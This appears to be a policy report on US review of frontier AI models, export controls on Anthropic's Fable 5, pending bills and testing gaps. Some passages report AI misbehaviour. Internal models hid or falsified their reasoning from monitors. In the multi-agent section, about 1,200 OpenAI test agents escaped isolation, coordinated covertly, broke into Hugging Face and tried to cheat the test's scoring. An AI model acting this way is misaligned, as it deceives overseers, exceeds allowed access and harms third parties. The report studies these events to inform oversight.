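The evidence of hidden flaws is also thin. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because it warns that ordinary security tests might miss problems, which is true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of three companies the committees studied, told them that it treats all output from the models as untrusted, a precaution that is also sensible with American models.

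### Models that stay inside their developers

The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 never starts if the developer has no plan to give the model to trusted partners.

Anthropic has at least one model in this position. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company described an unreleased model noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and data generation. Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of the new model because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

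Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her more than two dozen sources described models far more powerful than the public ones and hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

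The sources are anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a strong reason to review unreleased models too.

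An internal model can cause harm that a release review won't catch, either by acting against its developer's wishes or by speeding up the research that produces the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of public use because of this effect on research. It also points out that rules often exempt "research" and cover "deployment", so a company can describe a model it uses for daily work as a research project.

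Disclosure would be the mildest remedy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report what an internal model can do, how staff use it, what safety measures apply and who is in charge. Developers could put this in the private reports that laws such as California's SB 53 already require.

Officials could also examine models earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests running evaluations during training as well as afterwards, to find dangers sooner. A stricter rule would require a review before employees start using the model. Anthropic trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, so reviewing them all would be impractical. A better trigger for review might be the first time a model does routine work for staff, or gets access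 to the company's code or the internet.

Such a review is feasible, because outsiders have already done something close to it. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that it had access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

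Even a review before internal use could come too late, because testing a model means running it. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in escaped during a test of its hacking ability. Officials would need to check the test environment before the first dangerous test, as well as the results afterward.

### When a result goes out of date

After a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview outscored the April version, the AI Security Institute concluded that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new release.

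The table suggests when to test again.

| What changes | Who would know | Possible trigger for a retest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | The developer | A clear rise on a short standard test |
| The model gets new tools | The developer, or a customer who builds them | A new kind of access, such as control of a computer |
| Users can afford longer runs | Nobody in particular | A fixed date, or a large fall in price |
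| The developer loosens the safeguards | The developer | Any change that lets more dangerous requests through |

Further training is the easiest change to report but the hardest to judge, because developers adjust their models all the time. De Mooy wants reviewers to look for "material" changes after the main training run. Developers could use a short automated test to decide which changes are material. With 200 tasks, a rise in the score from 50 to 60 percent would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The test would cost less than $1,200 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices and UK AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A developer could therefore run it on every update and call the testers only when the score jumped.

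Larger computing budgets are harder to deal with because they can change the result even if the model stays the same. GPT-5.5 solved five of UK AISI's six longest hacking tasks on every attempt under the usual limit. When the institute removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. This problem is growing because the newest models benefit most from longer runs.

If the price of running a model halved every six months, an attacker with $1,000 could buy four times as many tokens after a year. Testers could allow for this by giving the model ten times the budget they expect attackers to have now. If prices kept falling at that rate, the result would stay relevant for about 20 months, unless something else changed first.

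A developer can tell officials when it lets a model control a web browser, but it may not know what tools its customers have built. With an open-weight model, officials may have nobody to ask. The coding platform Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Officials could reasonably expect Cursor to test the new model, but a criminal who built on the same model wouldn't report it.

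### Many agents working together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software. The company ran many copies as agents with reduced safeguards, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. It later said that the prototype was for internal use and never meant for release.

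Three researchers from METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had meant to give them. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, which differs slightly from OpenAI's first account.

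Together the agents reached milestones that similar agents probably couldn't have reached alone, even with much more time. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. A test that gives one agent one task can't show what agents can do together.

The number of agents also matters. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its environment. In ten separate test runs, there is a 99 percent chance that none will. Among 1,200 agents, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will, and if they can communicate, it can show the rest how.

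Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided not to stop the test. An internal team had seen an agent using such a board a month earlier. The alert came the day after GPT-5.6's limited preview began, while officials were still deciding whether the model was ready for general release.

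OpenAI's technical report calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. It also says that in a later test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product. That may not be enough when so many agents are running. If 120 of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack, a 100-fold reduction still leaves about one.

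De Mooy proposes reviewing whole systems of agents, including which tools and data they can reach and how failures could spread. She would also hold whoever assembles the system responsible for it. This seems right in principle, but customers can combine models and tools in more ways than anyone could test.

A standard group test would be more practical. Testers could run 100 agents that can communicate and 100 that can't, give both groups the same total budget, and compare the results to measure what cooperation adds. Some of the tasks should be impossible, because these seem to have provoked the worst behavior at OpenAI. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

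At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy, a run with 100 agents would cost about $17,000 and a run with 1,200 about $200,000. Ten of the larger runs would use a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. The smaller test is affordable but could miss behavior that appears only in larger groups. It would also need a network with no route to real systems, which OpenAI found harder to build than it sounds.

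Monitoring will probably have to be the main safeguard for systems that customers build. When OpenAI ran its automatic review software on records from the breach, the software flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had the software in its products but had left it out of the test.

### Whether review drives users to foreign models

Strict review of American models could backfire if it pushes people towards Chinese models that no American official has cleared. Americans already use these models heavily. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that 60 percent of the tokens in its American requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

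That figure is a poor guide to the whole market. It leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, so it could understate Chinese models' share. But it could also overstate that share, because it leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because people who use a service for comparing models may care more than most about price.

The reasons companies give for using Chinese models have little to do with review. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, told the House committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The timing also counts against the objection. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) described growing adoption of Chinese models on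 29 April, before President Trump signed the executive order in June.

A short review should have little effect on this. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a customer who wants the most capable model is still better off waiting 30 days for an American one. An indefinite refusal would be different, because the open-weight models would eventually catch up. Researchers can't measure the effect from a single month's market share. They would need to compare similar customers before and after a restriction.

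Sudden shutdowns may drive away more customers than reviews do. When the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, businesses that relied on it learned they could lose an important supplier overnight. Nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded. But Chinese models carry political risks, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out for that reason.

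The objection is more convincing for security work, where restrictions on American models can leave defenders with worse tools. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the July attack. The programmer Simon Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure (Willison (2026)). This is a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but not to skip the review.

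The House chairmen also want a national program to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. The program could give price-conscious companies a domestic alternative, and Uren considers it one of the report's best ideas. But nobody could recall those models either, so testing them before publication would matter more than for a closed model. The government's framework covers only closed models, according to people briefed on it.

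## Legal authority, secrecy and accountability

No federal law requires an American developer to show officials a model or get their permission before releasing it. When the Commerce Department wanted to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which exist mainly to keep goods and technology with military uses away from rivals. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before used them to control access to an AI model. The dispute ended before any court decided whether this use of export controls was legal.

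### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a license. Its rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If it shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its Ohio office, US law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

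BIS usually asks for public comments before it makes a new rule. It can act much faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a license for particular transactions, effective immediately. BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal bases that the Commerce Department cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the letter badly, because the letter required a license for foreign nationals of every country and didn't identify the military-intelligence use. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the rules. This provision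 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and it seems to fit a new AI model better, but it still covers only exports.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs, and any access to it at all.

Model weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. Copying them to a server in another country would be an export in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent.

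Some outputs might also count as technology. If Fable 5 gave someone in another country the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer could arguably be an export. But only a tiny share of answers would fit this description. To justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models, not particular outputs, and didn't identify any controlled items that the outputs might help someone build.

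The directive therefore depended mostly on the idea that access itself is an export, which the essay considers "a considerable stretch". A user sends a prompt and gets back text, which can show how capable the model is but doesn't give the user its weights, design or source code. In 2016, BIS explained that letting a foreigner see an item briefly doesn't necessarily release its technology, and that potential access doesn't either, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

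The government would probably reply that a customer who asks enough questions can work out the recipes. This is distillation, the copying method that Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With a lot of effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version users run, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

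The distillation argument is also too broad. Competitors can distill any capable model, so by this argument nearly every answer that an American chatbot gives a foreigner would be an export. Limiting each customer's use would address the risk without cutting off everyone else.

Rozenshtein points out that export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. The vote suggests that many lawmakers saw a gap in the law, though a bill that has passed only one chamber is only modest evidence of what existing law means.

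Other laws don't clearly fill this gap. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

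Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, is more skeptical. Based on the published arguments, the directive probably had a strong legal basis for foreign employees who worked with the weights and a weak one for everybody else.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it had lost its main development tool overnight. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

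Legion argued that the directive went beyond the export-control law and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped its claims, Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

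Anthropic never challenged the directive in court. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results from negotiating than from suing. This is probably good advice, but if every company follows it, no court will ever rule on such directives. American courts can sometimes rule on a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could decide it, but someone has to keep the case going, and a customer that has its product back has little reason to pay for that.

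### Why a voluntary review can feel compulsory

Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, though officials seem to have considered a mandatory approach. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review of frontier models compulsory. A later draft would have given the government 90 days of access instead of 30.

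But HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a company to refuse a voluntary review. Suppose a day offline costs a company five times as much as a day's delay before launch, because customers lose a product they already depend on. A 19-day shutdown like Fable 5's would then cost as much as a 95-day delay. Accepting a 30-day review would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a shutdown by more than about 32 percentage points. For a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's, a cut of 14 points would be enough.

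Nobody outside the government knows how much cooperation reduces the chance of a shutdown. Anthropic showed officials Fable 5 before launching it and still received the letter. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in August that the process had no legal basis and rested only on official pressure and the companies' calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

The threat may be easier to carry out next time. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it does, a future order could exclude foreigners without shutting out Americans, which might also make officials more willing to issue one.

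### Three bills before Congress

Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should give it standards and a defined process. By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

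Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November without Obernolte's formal support. Some details in the table come from the July text and may have changed.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
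| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations (July text) | Plan to release an advanced model | Plan to release a frontier model or use it internally |
| Testing | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
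| Deadlines | Orders last about 45 days, or up to 90 once final (July text) | Approval must come before release | Emergency powers almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, explains that the July version counted both the original training and any substantial later modification towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer couldn't escape the law by finishing training after launch. Every developer above the threshold would have had to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed a safety framework and an annual independent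 audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

The July bill's emergency power covered development and internal use as well as release. The time limits in the table, which come from PolicyRisk's summary, would not have shortened the Fable 5 episode, because the government lifted those controls after 18 days. The standard of proof would have been a more useful protection, because officials would have had to argue that a jailbreak Anthropic considered minor posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

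The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a license for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. The main advantage would be that developers would know they needed approval and from whom. The main danger is that a regulator as short of staff as CAISI is now would hold up harmless models.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the current review does not. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, so the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or organizations. If a model broke into another company during a test,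 as OpenAI's did in July, the victim could seek compensation even if no official had foreseen the danger.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months. At the doubling time that UK AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. Officials would have to rely on the emergency powers in the meantime, before the evaluators were in place.

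The bills' treatment of state law is a defeat for the technology industry, which wants one national standard. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The burden of differing state laws seems manageable for frontier developers, since there are few such developers and each could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

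A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in because of how it defines the incidents and systems it covers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

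Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. It would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks, so it has obvious reasons to want a judge involved. Requiring a judge is still reasonable, but the bar may be too high for cyberattacks, where officials may have strong evidence that a model is dangerous but no way to estimate the damage in dollars.

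None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has opposed anything that might hold back the industry. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and it has one Republican sponsor.

### Secret tests and published thresholds

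The public is getting less information about government testing. De Mooy wrote that, days after President Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. CAISI still published results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have meant the halt to cover only American ones. If so, readers of CAISI's reports would learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not American ones, and could not easily tell whether the government judges both by the same standard.

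A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model to pass, and a detailed account of a jailbreak can teach people to use it. These are good reasons to keep the contents of a test secret, but they don't justify keeping the whole framework unpublished, as the administration has done.

De Mooy argues that officials could classify the tests and publish the thresholds, as they have done for decades with other technology. Export rules once set the key length at which encryption software needed a license, and they still set performance thresholds for computer hardware. A company could check its product against the published limit without knowing how the government's codebreakers worked. She wants a similar public threshold for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether officials will review its model.

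The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an engineer can look up the length of an encryption key, while a developer can only find out whether its model passes a secret hacking test by letting the government run the test. Even if the government published a threshold such as "takes over a well-defended company network without help in half of its attempts", developers would have to guess how hard the test network was. Officials could reduce the guesswork by releasing old tests when they replace them. A developer whose model easily solved last year's test would then know to expect a review.

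De Mooy also proposes five questions that any developer, customer or member of Congress should be able to answer. The table applies them to the events of June and July 2026.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Published categories of capability and a standard of evidence | Officials restricted GPT-5.6 before the benchmark was due |
| How long can review last? | A maximum period, then release by default | No published rule determined when GPT-5.6's preview had to end |
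| Who gets access? | Published criteria | OpenAI didn't disclose its roughly 20 partners |
| What can a developer do about a mistake? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | Anthropic negotiated with the department that had issued the order |
| What does the public learn? | Prompt notice of restrictions and yearly statistics | The public read the Fable 5 letter because Bloomberg published it |

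Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Without those details, a company can't identify and correct errors in the government's reasoning. Having to write down their reasons would also push officials to check their case before sending an order.

De Mooy suggests that the government could report how many models it reviewed and the length and outcome of each review without revealing technical findings. An agency that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. After repeated failures, its authority would expire unless Congress renewed it. The risk of losing authority is a stronger incentive than a deadline, as the still-unpublished framework suggests.

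### Who sets the standard and who applies it

The NSA's director leads the work on the classified benchmark and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes.

One proposal would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, nonprofit organizations that work mainly for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and contracts with the relevant agencies. Unlike many private evaluators, they don't depend on AI companies for money, so they have no financial stake in the results. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for federal use.

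This would protect the assessors from pressure by developers but not by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A center that depends on the Pentagon for most of its income may hesitate to report that a Pentagon agency's benchmark is flawed. The Energy Department sponsors similar centers, including Los Alamos, which would be more independent of the NSA.

An outside assessment also takes time, and the review lasts at most 30 days. To avoid delaying individual models, the assessor could check the benchmark once or twice a year and then recheck a random sample of the NSA's decisions. That would catch a faulty test, though perhaps too late for the first companies it affected.

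### Political independence

Formally separating roles helps only if the people in them can give unwelcome answers. The White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days, before he could have published anything, and his successors know they could lose the job just as quickly.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives companies a more direct reason to worry. Anthropic had tried to limit military use of its models, objecting in particular to fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal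 and baseless’*).

In a separate case in Washington, however, a divided panel of appeals judges let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made it harder to believe that the Fable 5 directive was only about a jailbreak. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, received a request rather than an order to limit its next model.

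But the two cases differed in other ways. Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak, so they couldn't limit the launch. Officials also say they asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and it refused, which Anthropic denies. The available facts fit both an honest security decision and a hostile one. With published criteria, outsiders could better compare how the government treated two similar models from different companies.

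The power to choose early customers raises the same problem. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. All three bills would give the new powers to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so the bills alone would not solve the problem.

Congress could protect CAISI's director by requiring the president to explain a removal in advance. The law already requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. President Trump ignored this requirement in January 2025 when he removed more than a dozen of them, so the protection is weak. Requiring CAISI to send its test results to the relevant committees and the White House at the same time might work better. A president could still fire the director but would find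 it harder to suppress the results.

### Allies and China

Foreign governments and companies depend on these decisions but have no part in them. The Fable 5 letter defined foreign nationals with no exception for allies, so the definition covered British hospitals and Chinese military laboratories alike, as well as the UK AISI officials who test American models for jailbreaks. The Commerce Department could have written a narrower definition, since export rules often treat allies more leniently than rivals and the regulation it cited applies only to certain countries.

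HSF Kramer warns companies outside the United States that they could suddenly lose access to important AI tools, and advises them to check their contracts and prepare alternatives. Multinational companies may also find that their American staff have access to a model but can't share it with colleagues abroad. A government that uses American models in its hospitals or tax offices faces the same risks. It can keep a second supplier ready or run an open-weight model on its own servers, though either may mean using a weaker model.

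Britain is in an especially awkward position because UK AISI publishes some of the best evidence on what American models can do but has no say in who may use them. The United States could easily reduce the problem by exempting allied testing bodies from any future order. These bodies are unlikely to misuse a model, and a government worried about a jailbreak needs as many skilled testers as it can get.

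China has spelled out what counts as an AI export in more detail than the United States has. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

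The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one aim of the rules. Chinese developers could probably keep releasing open-weight models, but officials would gain a way to hold back a model they considered too valuable or too dangerous to share. If officials did hold models back, their American counterparts could no longer assume that a capable open-weight model would appear a few months after each American one.

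### Speed and fixed procedure

The best argument for giving officials broad discretion is that a dangerous model can do harm while lawyers are still drafting. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive for this reason. If officials believe that a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the exports first and settle the technical merits later. Discretion also lets officials act on evidence they can't publish, such as intelligence that a foreign agency is already using the jailbreak. They can also end a restriction quickly. The Commerce Department lifted the Fable 5 controls in 18 days, which would be fast for a formal licensing process.

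The case for fixed procedure is that quick decisions are often wrong and someone must be able to correct them. Businesses can also plan around a known rule, which they cannot do with a government letter that arrives without warning. A company that expects fair treatment is more likely to tell officials about a weakness in its model, which gives them the information they need to act quickly.

The two sides disagree less than the June dispute suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Loveless observes that both sides accept the government's authority to restrict dangerous AI exports but differ over how serious the danger must be and what process officials should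 follow.

American surveillance law combines speed with review. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The judges have security clearances and hear the evidence in secret. A similar rule for AI would let the Commerce Department suspend a model at once, but the department would have to justify the suspension to a judge within a week or lift it.

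Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter on 12 June, but by 19 June it would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get from other models. CAISI could have tested this in that week, and the judge could have kept Fable 5 offline if the results supported the government.
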